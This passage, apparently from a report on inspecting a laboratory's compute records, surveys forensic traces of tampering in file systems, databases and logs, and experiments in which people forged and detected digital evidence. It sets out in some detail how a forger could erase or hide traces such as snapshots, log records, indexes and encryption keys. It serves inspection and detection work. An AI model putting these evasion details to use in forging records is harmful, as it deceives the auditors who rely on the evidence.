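Deleting the change journal removes this evidence but leaves other traces. Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal* states that deletion resets the update sequence number of every file on the disk to zero. Palmbach and Breitinger found that Windows also logs the deletion as event 3079. A new journal has a new identifier, although Microsoft's *Using the Change Journal Identifier* notes that the identifier can also change when a disk moves between computers with different versions of NTFS. Administrators sometimes delete the journal just to free disk space.

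Windows can also make snapshots, called volume shadow copies. The guide *USN Journal* recommends looking in them for older copies of the change journal. If the journal spans 18 hours and the laboratory makes a shadow copy every night, the copies together cover three quarters of the month, including the afternoon of 24 March.

### Inodes and the journal on ext4

ext4, the most common Linux file system, stores each file's metadata in a structure called an inode. The Linux kernel documentation's *Index Nodes* lists five times in it: last access, last change to the contents, last change to the inode, creation and deletion. The ordinary system call for reading file metadata doesn't return the last two, so an examiner reads them with a tool that opens the file system directly.

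Linux programs can set the times of a file's last access and last content change, but normally not the time of its inode's last change. *Breaking Time* (2025) tested the usual methods of changing timestamps on Linux and confirmed that the standard command alters the first two. A forger who reset the content date of a text file on ext4 would therefore leave the same kind of second-order trace as on NTFS, in the inode's change time. A storage owner who edits the disk from another machine can set any of these timestamps to any value.

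For the files of a working database, the time of the last content change is almost useless as evidence, because legitimate work updates it all day. The creation time is more useful, because it shows when a table was rewritten or restored.

The ext4 journal records whole blocks, usually 4 kB each. By default it contains only metadata, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Journal (jbd2)*, so file contents such as the figure 4,096 are not written to it. An inode normally takes up 256 bytes, so a block holds 16 of them, and a change to any of those 16 files copies all 16 inodes into the journal. An examiner may therefore find several dated versions of the job list's inode there, some from before the edit. An older version can also show which disk blocks held the file's earlier contents.

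Each transaction in the ext4 journal has a number and a commit time. Once ext4 has written the changes to their final place, it no longer needs the transaction, but the blocks usually stay in the journal until new ones overwrite them. Linux can also blank the journal. The documentation suggests this for organizations that have promised to delete data by a deadline, so an empty journal may be the result of a privacy policy.

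To improve speed, E2fsprogs, the standard tools for ext4, raised the default journal size from 128 MB to 1 GB for file systems larger than 128 GB (E2fsprogs release notes, 2016). Ts'o (2017), in *Saw your commit*, calculated that a server deleting files continuously could, in the worst case, write 750 MB to the journal in five seconds. At that rate, a 1 GB journal would fill in about seven seconds, while a server writing 10 kB of metadata a second would take about 30 hours to fill it.

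| Journal | What an examiner can read | Usual default size | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTFS: $LogFile | Metadata before and after a change | 64 MB or less | 2 to 3 hours of normal use |
| NTFS: change journal | File name, time and kind of change | 32 MB | Up to days on a quiet computer, hours or minutes on a busy server |
| ext4 journal | Copies of whole metadata blocks, with commit times | 1 GB on large disks | Seconds in the worst case, a day or more on a quiet server |

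### Copy-on-write file systems

NTFS and ext4 usually overwrite a file's contents in place. ZFS, Btrfs and Apple's APFS are copy-on-write file systems, which write changed data to free space and then redirect the pointers to it. The old block stays on the disk until the system reuses its space.

ZFS arranges its blocks in a tree. Portland State University's *ZFS Forensics* describes the pointer to each block as a 128-byte structure containing the block's location, its checksum and the number of the transaction group in which ZFS wrote it. When a block changes, its parent block needs a new pointer to it, so ZFS must also write a new version of the parent, and so on up to the root. Changing the number of chips recorded for one job therefore produces a branch of new blocks, all with the same transaction group number.

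A transaction group is a batch of writes that ZFS completes together. *ZFS fundamentals* (2012) explains that the groups have consecutive 64-bit numbers. By default, ZFS starts a new group about every five seconds, or sooner under heavy load. Btrfs and APFS also number their transactions, so an examiner can put writes in order on all three systems.

Taking a snapshot on such a system takes almost no time or space. The snapshot preserves the current root of the tree, and from then on the file system may not reuse any block that root leads to. ZFS snapshots are read-only, but Btrfs snapshots are writable by default, so an inspector should check which kind the laboratory has. On a Mac, the backup program Time Machine normally deletes its local APFS snapshots after about a day.

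### Comparing two snapshots

Suppose the laboratory stores its database on ZFS, takes a snapshot at midnight at the end of each day, and keeps each snapshot for 60 days. The inspector copies the snapshots of 23 and 24 March to another machine and starts PostgreSQL on each copy. PostgreSQL starts as it would after a power failure at midnight and repairs the database from the write-ahead log. This works only if the snapshot captures the tables and the log at the same instant.

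| Snapshot at the end of | Transaction group of the snapshot | Chips for job 48213 | Group that wrote the row's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 6,332,720 | 4,096 | 6,310,450 |
| 23 March | 6,350,000 | 4,096 | 6,310,450 |
| 24 March | 6,367,280 | 512 | 6,360,800 |

A row-by-row comparison lists every difference between the two nights. At this laboratory, those are the day's new jobs, about 40 corrections and job 48213, now at 512 chips. An honest correction would look the same as a forged one, so the inspector needs a reason for each change to an old entry. Because the comparison uses the values themselves, it still works if the forger bypassed the database and changed the file directly, or rewrote the whole table afterwards to remove old row versions.

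The group numbers help date the forgery. Group 6,360,800 came 10,800 groups after the midnight snapshot, which at five seconds each is 15 hours, so the block was written at three in the afternoon. PostgreSQL may have held the changed page in memory for some minutes before writing it. The number also applies to the whole block, so if someone had corrected another job on the same block at six o'clock, the inspector could say only that the forgery happened by six.

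Snapshots can't help with a figure that was false from the start, or with one that the forger changed before the first midnight.

To remove the old figure from the series, someone would have to destroy all 21 snapshots from 3 to 23 March. An inspector who arrives on 10 April and finds nightly snapshots for February and from 24 March onwards, but none in between, has good reason to ask why. A single missing snapshot is much less suspicious. If only the one from 23 March were missing, the inspector would still see 4,096 on the 22nd and 512 on the 24th, and could narrow the edit to two days instead of one. A single missing snapshot can completely hide a record that somebody added after the previous snapshot and removed before the next.

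Snapshots can also be missing because a disk was full, a scheduled task failed or the server was off. Transaction group numbers help check whether the server was off, because ZFS does not advance them while the machine is down. If it was down for most of 23 March, the snapshots of 22 and 24 March should be well under the usual 34,560 groups apart. Many organizations also delete older snapshots on a schedule, for example keeping only one a week after the first two weeks, but that leaves regular gaps, in February as well as March.

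Destroying a snapshot changes the file system, and manpage.me's *ZFS Features and Terminology* explains that ZFS carries out such operations as part of a transaction group. ZFS also records administrative commands, including those that create and destroy snapshots, on the same disks as the data. A storage owner can still build a new set of disks with a false history, or send the inspector a copy without its snapshots. Some products refuse to delete a snapshot before a set date, which protects it from an administrator but not necessarily from whoever owns the hardware.

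### Log files and their order

Programs normally add new entries at the end of a log file, so the order of the lines shows the order in which they were written, even if the clock was wrong. An entry dated 3 March between two from 24 March needs an explanation, such as a delayed message or a jump in the clock. The Windows event log and the system journal on most Linux servers also number their entries, which makes a missing one easier to notice.

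In log rotation, the system closes a log file when it reaches a certain size or age, starts a new one and eventually deletes the oldest. The usual Linux tool, logrotate, rotates logs weekly in its standard configuration and keeps four old files, often compressed. A gzip file can contain the original file's modification time, which an investigator can compare with the time of the last log entry.

Windows event logs cover only a short period by default. The forensic software company Cyber Triage says they are usually 20 MB, enough for about 15,000 records. A Windows 11 computer with a single user and the company's recommended settings writes about 7,000 security records a day, so the log covers about two days. One of the company's clients had switched on every auditing option without enlarging the log and had only 30 minutes of history.

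### A missing archive

To avoid losing records, the laboratory sets Windows to archive the security log each time it fills up. At 7,000 records a day, a file of 15,000 covers a little over two days. In April the inspector receives these archives:

| Archive | First record | Last record | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,001 | 415,000 | 19 March to early 21 March |
| B | 415,001 | 430,000 | 21 March to the morning of 23 March |
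| (none) | | | |
| D | 445,001 | 460,000 | 25 March to midday on 27 March |

The record numbers jump from 430,000 to 445,001. The 15,000 missing records would fill exactly one file and, at the usual rate, cover the afternoon of 24 March. They must have existed, because Windows had already used their numbers by the time it wrote archive D.

Routine expiry does not explain the gap, since it removes the oldest files first and archives A and B are still there. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as a full archive disk on the 25th or a failed copy, in which case the System log should contain an error from that morning. If archives from January and February are missing in the same irregular way, the laboratory's archiving task is probably unreliable.

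Removing only the incriminating records would leave a smaller jump in the record numbers. If archive C existed and went straight from record 439,377 to 439,381, three records would be missing from around three o'clock on 24 March. To close the gap, a forger would have to renumber the 5,620 later records in that file and every record in the archives after it, and the result would still differ from any copy the forger couldn't reach. Clearing a whole log is easier to detect. When someone clears the security log, Windows writes event 1102 to the emptied log. Palmbach and Breitinger found that when someone clears the Application or System log, Windows writes event 104 to the System log, with the time and the user who did it.

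Plain text logs usually have no record numbers, so a missing line leaves no gap in the numbering. The inspector can instead look for entries that should appear on a schedule. If a maintenance task writes a line every hour and the line for 15:00 on 24 March is missing, somebody may have deleted it along with the lines they meant to remove, or the server may have been restarting.

The gap left by a deleted log file can disappear over time. Suppose logrotate renames the Linux server's logs every Sunday, numbering the last four weeks' files from 1 for the newest to 4 for the oldest. If 24 March is a Tuesday, the file for that week becomes number 1 on 29 March. If someone then deletes it, number 1 is missing at first, number 2 is missing the following week, and on 26 April the gap drops off the end of the series. An inspector who arrives in May finds all four files. Dated file names avoid the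 renumbering, but the gap still disappears once every file from before it has expired.

Gaps in logs are common on healthy systems, even without a crash. The Linux system journal drops messages when a faulty program writes too many at once, though it normally logs how many it dropped. Logs that use local time also skip an hour when summer time begins, which in many countries happens in March. The inspector can check for this gap against a calendar.

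Many organizations forward log entries to a central server as they are written, which puts a second copy under another administrator's control. The copies often differ for harmless reasons. Older forwarding methods lose messages when the network is busy, and Cyber Triage notes that most central systems leave out many of the most useful records because of their volume, so an entry that exists only on the original machine is unremarkable. But if the central server has a login from 24 March that the original log lacks, and the original should still cover that day, something removed the entry after it was forwarded. Some logging systems also seal their entries cryptographically so that later changes can be detected.

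### Solid-state drives and encryption

Much of the evidence described so far consists of remnants, data that nobody needs any more but are still on the disk. On a magnetic disk, remnants last until something overwrites them, but solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, handle them differently.

When a file system frees a block, it can send the drive a command, called TRIM on many drives, that marks the contents as no longer needed. NTFS normally sends it when someone deletes a file, and many Linux systems send it in a weekly batch. The drive can then erase the block at any time, and many drives immediately start returning only zeros for it, even if the flash chips still contain the old data. A deleted copy of the job list that might have stayed on a magnetic disk for months can become unreadable within seconds or days.

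TRIM affects only space that the file system has freed. The old version of the row for job 48213 is inside a table file that is still in use, so TRIM does not affect it. The same applies to old entries in $LogFile and the ext4 journal, because the file system keeps their space reserved. If the forger rewrites the whole table, the database deletes the old table file and its blocks become eligible for TRIM. A rewrite therefore destroys more evidence on a solid-state drive than on a magnetic one. ZFS does not send TRIM commands automatically by default, so blocks from a destroyed snapshot may last longer on ZFS.

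Flash memory can also retain overwritten data, which helps the inspector. A drive can't overwrite a small piece of flash in place because it must first erase a much larger block, and each block survives only a limited number of erasures. The drive's controller therefore spreads the wear by writing each new version to a different place, a practice known as wear levelling. If a system administrator overwrites 4,096 with 512 in the database file, the old bytes may remain in the flash for a while at a location the computer can no longer address. Reading them requires access to the chips or to the manufacturer's own functions. The controller also keeps erasing old blocks whenever the drive has power, including while an examiner is copying it.

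Full-disk encryption can make even those bytes useless. The drive or operating system encrypts everything it writes, and an examiner with the key can read files and remnants as on any other disk. Without the key, the whole disk looks like random data. Destroying the key takes moments and makes everything on the disk unreadable, including old rows, journal entries, deleted files and the live records.

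Organizations routinely destroy a disk's encryption key when they retire the disk, so a laboratory could copy its current files to a new disk on 26 March, destroy the old disk's key and plausibly present the move as ordinary maintenance. The current records would survive, but the remnants and any snapshots it chose not to copy would be lost. An inspector could still date the move from the age of the new file system and check whether the laboratory had planned it before 24 March.

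## Laboratory tests of methods for detecting tampering

The design of a database or file system suggests which traces an edit should leave, but not whether an examiner would find them. Researchers test this by making an edit themselves and then searching for it with the method they want to evaluate. Because they know what they changed, they can count what the method finds and misses. Few also run the method on a large set of unedited records, so there are more figures for detection than for false positives (unedited records that the method flags).

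### Matching an index against its table

If a forger edits a database's file directly, the table changes but the indexes keep the old value. In 2018, Wagner and colleagues tested a program that looks for this mismatch. It carves the table and its indexes from the stored files, checks that each index is still in sorted order, and compares each index entry with the row it points to. A row without an index entry may be a forged addition, and a row that differs from its entry may contain a forged value. An entry that points to blank space suggests someone wiped a row.

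The main test used a 2.4 GB table of invented orders in PostgreSQL, with ordinary indexes on the order number, date and revenue. The team also added a hash index, which stores a hash of each revenue figure instead of the figure itself. They shut down the database, edited the table's file and recomputed the checksums of the changed pages.

| Edit to the table's file | Rows edited | Found with ordinary indexes | Found with the hash index |
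|---|---|---|---|
| Rows added | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue changed | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Rows wiped | 3,085 | 3,085 | 3,085 |

The added rows reused existing order numbers, which the database would normally forbid. It raised no error because it checks for duplicates only when it inserts a row itself. The same query could then return different results depending on how the database found the rows. The total revenue for one day was 34,600,180,980 when the database used an index, and 100,000 less when it read the whole table. An inspector could run such pairs of queries on a copy of the database without special software.

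The ordinary index detected every changed value except the one the team had tried to hide. In 40 of the 41 rows, they lowered the revenue by 100,000 in the table and left the index alone. In the last row, they changed 3,271,986 to 3,271,987 in both the table and the revenue index. The ordinary index missed this change because the two copies agreed and the new figure still fell between its neighbours, which kept the index sorted. The hash index detected it because the stored hash no longer matched the table. Overwriting that hash with the right one would almost certainly have put it out of order, since even neighbouring numbers have unrelated hashes.

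The score of 40 out of 41 is less reassuring than it looks because the ordinary index missed the only edit that imitated a careful forger. Larger changes are easier to detect, since the new value is more likely to be out of order in the index. But if a treaty limited jobs to 4,000 chips, a forger might only need to change 4,096 to 3,990, and the new value could easily fit between its neighbours.

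The method can't detect changes in columns without an index. If the laboratory had indexed job numbers but not chip counts, the method would have missed the edit to job 48213. The team could recover only the values in indexed columns for the wiped orders.

Wagner and colleagues also assume that the forger is a system administrator who cannot run privileged database commands and does not know which hash function the extra index uses. This assumption may be realistic for a dishonest employee, but a forger working for the laboratory could also have database administrator access and rebuild every index, including the hash index.

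Wagner and colleagues describe one way false alarms arise, but they did not measure a false-positive rate. A new row may overwrite one deleted row and part of the next. An old index entry for the second deleted row then points into the middle of the new row, so the program reports a wiped record. Checking the audit log could account for many of these cases, but the program did not do this. The test table was new and would have had few of these old index entries, whereas a job list in daily use could have many.

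Speed is another practical limit. The program carved PostgreSQL files at about 1 MB a second on the team's server, so a terabyte would take more than 11 days. The team therefore stored each page's checksum at one inspection and skipped most of the work on unchanged pages at the next. With 1% of pages changed, the rate rose to 58 MB a second, or about five hours for a terabyte. However, PostgreSQL's page checksum has only 16 bits, and a forger can adjust unused bytes on a page until its checksum matches the old one. An inspector using this shortcut should store a cryptographic hash of each page instead.

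### After an index rebuild

A rebuilt index matches the forged table, so the team also tested whether the old index could still serve as evidence. They wiped 829 rows from a table of about 2,000 suppliers, rebuilt its index with the database's own command, and searched the database's files for pages of the old index.

| Database | Pages in the old index | Old pages left after the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
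| Oracle 11g | 10 | 10 |
| MySQL 5.7 | 6 | 2 |
| PostgreSQL 9.6 | 11 | 0 |

In Oracle, the complete old index still pointed to the wiped rows, so the matching method worked. In MySQL, the two surviving pages were weaker evidence because they were too few to check the structure of the index. PostgreSQL had put the new index in a new file and returned the old file's space to the file system, so the method could no longer detect the wiping.

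Wagner and colleagues thought an examiner could probably carve the old PostgreSQL index from an image of the whole disk, but they left this for later work. On a solid-state drive, the freed space may soon become unreadable. The team copied the files immediately after the rebuild, so the Oracle result does not show how long the old index would last on a working server. All three versions are now old, so an inspector would want to repeat the test on the version the laboratory uses.

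### Comparing storage with the audit log

A forger who edits through the database leaves the table and its indexes in agreement, so comparing the two does not reveal the edit. In 2017, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues tested a program for this case in *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches*. It recovers current and deleted rows from storage and looks for a command in the audit log that explains each one.

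In one trial, researchers deleted two rows from a MySQL table of 100,000 and removed the command from the log. They then deleted ten more rows with a command that stayed in the log. Carving recovered all 12 deleted rows, but the program flagged only one of the two deletions missing from the log. The other row met the condition in the logged command, so that command seemed to explain its deletion.

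Wagner and colleagues point out that a single unexplained row is enough to show that the log is incomplete. This helps when a forger deletes many rows, but a forger who needs to remove only one job has a better chance that a logged command will happen to explain the deletion. If the laboratory had legitimately deleted every job from a finished project, the logged command would also explain a secret deletion of job 48213 from the same project. Frequent snapshots reduce this problem because the examiner compares each change only with the commands given between two snapshots.

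A second trial measured how soon ordinary work destroys the evidence. The team secretly deleted one row and updated another in an Oracle table of 9,000 rows, and then repeatedly deleted ten rows and inserted twenty. The secretly deleted row survived two rounds, but a new row overwrote it in the third. Its values were still in two indexes, and the team could reconstruct enough of the row to show that no logged command explained its deletion. The update immediately overwrote the old value in the table, but a copy survived in an index.

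The 2017 paper describes database storage as "nearly impossible to spoof", but the same group dropped that assumption a year later when they edited database files themselves. Comparing storage with the log can still help detect direct edits. Suppose a forger changes job 48213 in the table's file and then rebuilds the indexes. The audit log would still contain the command that entered the job with 4,096 chips, and the row in storage would not match it. The forger would have to change that line of the log too, which is easy unless the laboratory has sent a copy elsewhere.

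### How long old rows last

Both methods depend on leftovers that the database may overwrite at any time. Wagner, Rasin and Grier (2016), in *Database image content explorer*, measured how many survive. They deleted 1,000 rows, either scattered or stored next to one another, from tables of 20,000 rows, then inserted two batches of 1,000 new rows.

| Database | Position of the 1,000 deleted rows | Recoverable at once | After 1,000 new rows | After 2,000 new rows |
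|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Scattered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Oracle | Adjacent | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| SQL Server | Scattered | 1,000 | 416 | 394 |
| SQL Server | Adjacent | 1,000 | 354 | 12 |

The difference comes from how each database reuses space. By default, Oracle reused the space of deleted rows only once a page was less than 39% full. The scattered deletions removed only about 5% of the rows on each page, so Oracle reused none of that space. SQL Server reused a gap as soon as a new row fitted into it. A forger who deletes one job leaves a gap like those left by the scattered deletions, which is the better case for the inspector.

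Updates left much less behind. After 1,000 scattered updates to a PostgreSQL table of 20,000 rows, the team could fully recover only 137 of the old versions. After another 1,000 updates, they could recover 92. Automatic vacuum probably did not remove the others, because by default it would not have started on such a table until 4,050 rows had changed. PostgreSQL had probably removed them while clearing space on individual pages for the new versions.

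The seven weeks before the next automatic vacuum are therefore a poor guide to how long the old version of job 48213 would last. In the test, about 86% of the old versions were gone by the time 5% of the table's rows had changed. A job list of 10,000 rows with 40 corrections a day reaches that point in under two weeks. An inspector who arrives on 10 April may well find the old version gone, even if no vacuum has run.

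Index entries lasted longer. The team used an SQL Server table of 30,000 customers, indexed by region, and tracked three regions, including Asia, with a total of 17,980 customers. When they deleted every customer in Asia, all 6,051 index entries for Asia remained recoverable. They then changed the region of every remaining customer, which left none of the original values in the table. They could still recover 7,186 (40%) of the 17,980 index entries, but only 1,080 of the 6,051 for Asia.

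Some leftover rows do not come from a user deleting data. Wagner and colleagues inserted 1,000 rows into an Oracle table, then rolled back the transaction. All 1,000 rows were still on the disk, marked as deleted. They also deleted 1,000 scattered rows from a PostgreSQL table and ran what they call a table rebuild. They describe rows moving within their pages, which is closer to an ordinary vacuum than to VACUUM FULL. Afterwards, the disk still held 16 of the deleted rows, along with extra copies of 1,134 rows that nobody had deleted. An inspector who treated every leftover row as a suppressed record would raise more than a thousand false alarms from that table.

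### Forged file dates on Windows

Palmbach and Breitinger tested how well Windows records expose forged file dates. They created four text files on a Windows 10 virtual machine on 1 March 2019. The next day, they changed the dates of three files, using a different forgery tool for each, and left the fourth file alone. The forged dates were about four hours later than the real ones, still on 1 March.

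Two of the five sources examined were files that Windows creates for convenience. A prefetch file helps a program start faster and records the times of up to eight of its most recent runs. A link file is a shortcut that Windows makes when someone opens a document.

| Source | Evidence of forgery | Forged files exposed |
|---|---|---|
| $LogFile | The dates before and after the change | 1 of 3 |
| Change journal | A metadata change on 2 March, when the file's own dates were all on 1 March | 3 of 3 |
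| Prefetch files | The forgery tool ran at the moment of that change | 3 of 3 |
| Link files | The shortcut was older than the file it pointed to | 3 of 3 |
| Event log | Nobody was logged in at the file's supposed time of creation | 3 of 3 |

These scores come from a test with three small files on an otherwise idle machine, which the researchers examined soon after the forgery. They had also turned on the change journal themselves. On a busy server, both journals might have lost their records by the next day.

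The experiment included only one unaltered file for comparison, so it can't establish a false-positive rate. Palmbach and Breitinger did find that a virus scan changed the access times of all the test files without changing their shortcuts, which looks like one of the signs of forgery. The login check would also wrongly flag files on a server, where scheduled programs create files at night with nobody logged in.

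In *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation*, Oh, Lee and Hwang (2024) argued that earlier methods based on the NTFS journals either mistook normal events for forgery or worked only in a few cases. They reported that their method, which combines the master file table with both journals, found forged dates that earlier methods had missed and correctly recognized normal events that those methods had flagged. They also tried it on malware from real attacks.

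An independent test the same year was less encouraging. For *Analysis of Timestamp Manipulation Detection Tools*, Santos (2024) prepared a Windows 11 disk with ordinary files and one file whose dates he had changed to August 1999. He then ran three detection programs on the disk, including Oh and colleagues' program, NTFS Log Tracker 1.9.

| Program | Items flagged | Result for the forged file |
|---|---|---|
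| Timestamp Analyser | 52,699 of 678,366 entries | Flagged |
| NTFS Log Tracker 1.71 | 4 | Missed |
| NTFS Log Tracker 1.9 | 5 | Missed the changed dates, but flagged the forgery tool |

Timestamp Analyser found the forged file but also flagged 52,698 other entries, a false-positive rate of about 7.8%. At that rate, an inspector checking a server with a million files would have to explain about 78,000 of them. The flagged entries included a Word document and an Excel workbook that Santos had created normally. The program also wrongly identified another, unflagged workbook as possibly coming from a disk with a different file system.

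Both versions of NTFS Log Tracker produced a list short enough to check by hand. Four items appeared in both lists and concerned deleted documents and a backward jump of the system clock. The new version's fifth item was a change-journal record showing that Windows had created a prefetch file for the forgery tool. This record was useful, but it was evidence of a known program, not of a changed date. Palmbach and Breitinger had warned that an examiner who looks for forgery tools this way will miss one that has been given a harmless name. The test included only one forged file, so it can't provide a detection rate for either version.

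Some false alarms arise because the rules behind these programs go out of date. Santos compared the effects of common file operations on timestamps with a published chart for an earlier release of Windows 11. His results differed from the chart for opening a file, moving it within a disk and moving it to another disk. He suggested that the change of release might be the reason, although he had also used different programs for some steps. Either way, an inspector should first repeat these operations on a machine set up like the laboratory's.

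### Linux dates and false clocks

For Linux, *Breaking Time* compared complete disk images from before and after each forgery. On ext3 and ext4, only a tool that edits the file system directly could change a file's creation time and the time of its inode's last change. Linux did not log the use of this tool. The disk held the forged times, but the running system kept showing the old ones from memory until someone unmounted the file system or cleared the memory. A restart would have the same effect, so an inspector can use this mismatch as evidence only before the next restart.

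The tool also failed to change the content modification time, so a file could appear to have been modified before it was created. The study treats this as a possible warning sign, but, as on NTFS, ordinary copying can produce the same pattern, so an examiner would need other evidence of tampering.

Setting the computer's clock back was the most complete way to forge a file's dates, because it gave all four the false time at once. It also left two traces: a new system log file dated to the false past, and a logged event showing that someone had switched off the service that keeps the clock correct. The forged dates appeared in the running system but not in the raw disk data, and the study does not fully explain why.

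Every method in the study also changed the login log and two system log files. These changes are weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary use of a Linux computer changes the same files. The study reports no error rates for any of these signs.

Jang, Lee and colleagues reported a similar test of false clocks on Android phones in 2026. They made calls, sent messages and used other everyday applications while the phone's clock was wrong. Call logs, voice recordings and browsing records mostly showed the false time. Some text messages, notes, emails and cloud records preserved a time from outside the phone, which the team used to detect the manipulation and estimate how far the clock was off. A laboratory that re-created its job list on a machine set to 3 March could likewise be exposed by any record that contained a time from someone else's server.

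### Destroying the evidence as well

After finding the traces of their forged dates, Palmbach and Breitinger tried to destroy the evidence in all five sources and then examined the machine again. They could not edit $LogFile directly, but a burst of file activity replaced its older entries. They deleted the prefetch and link files. From the disk's free space, they later recovered the dates of one prefetch file, but not its list of runs, and only the names of the link files.

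Windows logged the deletion of the change journal in the Application log, so clearing that log would remove the entry and leave only a record of the clearing. An inspector could tell from that record that somebody had emptied the log, and when, but not whether they had forged any dates. Palmbach and Breitinger concluded that none of the five sources could withstand a forger who attacked it.

Most of the other researchers did not go this far. In the 2017 database test, the team removed a command from the audit log but left the deleted rows in storage. In 2018, they altered the index for only one of 41 changed values. Santos left the forgery tool's prefetch record in place. These choices make sense for testing whether an edit leaves a trace, but they don't measure how often a forger who had read the same papers would leave the trace in place. To measure that, researchers would have to give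 other people the time and knowledge to hide their edits, then ask examiners to pick out the forgeries from unaltered records.

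## Experiments in which people forged digital evidence

Since 2016, researchers have had people, mostly students, forge digital evidence and then asked examiners to tell the forgeries from originals.

### Adding a website visit to a disk

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (2018), Freiling and Hösch gave graduate students of digital forensics a disk image (a complete copy of a computer's disk) and had them make it look as if someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it. Each student then examined one image, either another student's forgery or an original on which someone had really visited the site. The students knew that the chance of getting a forgery was 50%.

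In the first round of the experiment in *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), 13 students forged an image with any tools they liked. They had full control of every bit, like a storage owner working on a disk that is switched off. They spent between 2 and 21 hours on the task, and just under 9 on average. Eleven students then examined one image each and correctly identified all six forgeries and four of the five originals.

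Hösch said in the talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* that the examiners needed 386 minutes on average to recognize an original and 680 minutes to expose a forgery. Exposing a forgery still took less time than making it. Since the average forgery took less than 9 hours to make, the six that the examiners received must have been among those that took longer.

The only false alarm came from one of the most diligent examiners, who found log entries showing that the computer's time synchronization had been switched off. Hösch never found out why, but it was unrelated to the experiment. An inspector who searches a laboratory's servers for months will find many such oddities.

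One forger deleted log files and set a trap that would have erased the disk if the examiner had started the computer from it. The examiner spent longer on this disk image than on any other. The tampering was obvious, but the examiner had trouble proving what had happened. A laboratory could likewise delete its job list. An inspector would then know that the laboratory was hiding something, but not, for example, that job 48213 had used 4,096 chips.

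In the second round, the forgers no longer had the disk and had to write a program, which the researchers ran on the computer with full administrative rights. The program left traces of its own, and some forgers forgot to delete it. Six students examined two forgeries and four originals and judged all of them correctly. Freiling and Hösch concluded that forging becomes harder when the forger has less control.

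The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The median forging time rose between the rounds, but the average hardly changed. Nearly half of the forgers had dropped out by the second round, and those who worked longest in the first round also tended to work longest in the second, so the higher median may partly reflect which forgers stayed.

### Adding a connection to a memory image

Schneider and colleagues repeated the experiment with memory images, which are copies of a computer's working memory at one moment. The forgers had to plant traces of a connection to a server that sold drugs, as a corrupt investigator might to incriminate a suspect. Forging a memory image was harder than forging a disk. The 23 forgers spent between 5 and 38 hours on the task, with an average of more than 15.

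Twenty-two students examined one image each. They recognized all 12 originals and caught 8 of the 10 forgeries, taking a little over 6 hours on average. One of the two examiners who missed a forgery had spent only an hour on it, and the other was the only participant who had not taken the introductory forensics course. The two successful forgers had spent more time on their work than the other forgers.

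Most of the forgers edited the memory image by hand. Examiners caught them through inconsistencies, such as a missing login key or a connection with its two port numbers swapped. Six forgers instead set up a similar computer, made a real connection, copied the memory and corrected whatever did not fit the story. Their images looked more consistent, although one forger altered the times in the command history and forgot the programs' start times. One forgery of each type passed as genuine. A storage owner who rebuilds a database from an old backup would be using the second method.

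At a conference in Oslo in 2019, teams of professionals and academics had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 of these images. Schneider and colleagues analysed the answers of five teams, which together identified 75 of 91 forgeries. Some teams guessed, especially towards the end, so the result is a poor measure of what professionals can do with enough time.

### Removing a website visit

In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) asked participants to remove traces of a website visit from a disk without wiping it. A laboratory that wants to hide a job would likewise have to remove evidence rather than add it. The researchers ran the experiment twice with students and once as a conference contest, and compared the results with those of the four earlier experiments.

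| Task | Examiners | Forgeries caught | Originals recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit, full control | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a website visit through a program | 6 students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Add a connection to memory | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add a connection to memory, contest | 5 teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit, first attempt | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
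| Remove a website visit, second attempt | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit, contest | 14 teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Across the experiments, examiners caught 83% of the forgeries that added evidence and 69% of those that removed it. Two of the removal experiments had serious faults, so the difference is weak evidence that removals are harder to detect.

In the first attempt, the students did not know what counted as removal, and some wondered whether they could delete the whole browser history. The researchers changed the background story halfway through to settle such questions, which left some students better informed than others. In the contest, teams lost points for wrong answers and earned more for confident right ones, but they still guessed, and most claimed high confidence every time. They judged only 64 of 101 images correctly, while random guessing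 would have got about half right.

The second attempt had a clearer task, and its examiners caught 19 of 21 forgeries. It still paired forgers and examiners at random, so an expert might examine a careless forger's work, or a student with no time might examine a skilled forger's. Schneider and colleagues recommend running a small trial first, keeping only the convincing forgeries, and assigning at least two examiners to each.

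They also found success hard to define. An examiner may correctly call a disk forged because of some side effect of the editing, without finding the altered browser history. That would be enough to win a contest, but an inspector who accuses a laboratory needs to say which record it changed.

Schneider and colleagues had the impression that forgeries involving metadata are much easier to catch than those involving only content. Each corrected timestamp or pointer tends to contradict another. In job 48213, the forger changes only one number in the entry. Someone who does this directly in the database file has far less metadata to correct than a student who invents or erases a whole website visit, so these detection rates may overstate how often such an edit would be caught.

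### Forging dates on a running computer

For *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction*, ten master's students had two weeks to make it look as if the owner of a Windows computer had downloaded certain pictures before opening an email explaining that the pictures were illegal. The owner had actually opened the email first. The students had to work on the running system.

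All ten moved one event and left the other alone. Those who moved the email liked that this involved fewer files. Three students left the email alone because the mail server might hold an unaltered copy, although nobody had told them that an examiner would check the server.

The students dealt with second-order traces in different ways. Three tried not to create any, for example by running ordinary-looking programs from a USB stick, but they left traces of the stick itself. Two concentrated on the dates and largely ignored the traces of their own work. The other five removed the traces of their forgery, then the traces of that removal, and so on. The student who went furthest reported that each repair caused several new problems.

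Many failures had ordinary causes. Windows' virus scanner blocked one student's forgery tool. Another student misused an erasing program and overwrote all the free space on the disk. One accidentally gave every timestamp the same value. Two considered deleting the Windows event logs but decided that an empty log would look too suspicious. One of these two did not know how to edit the logs. Few students dealt with the file system's own records, such as the change journal.

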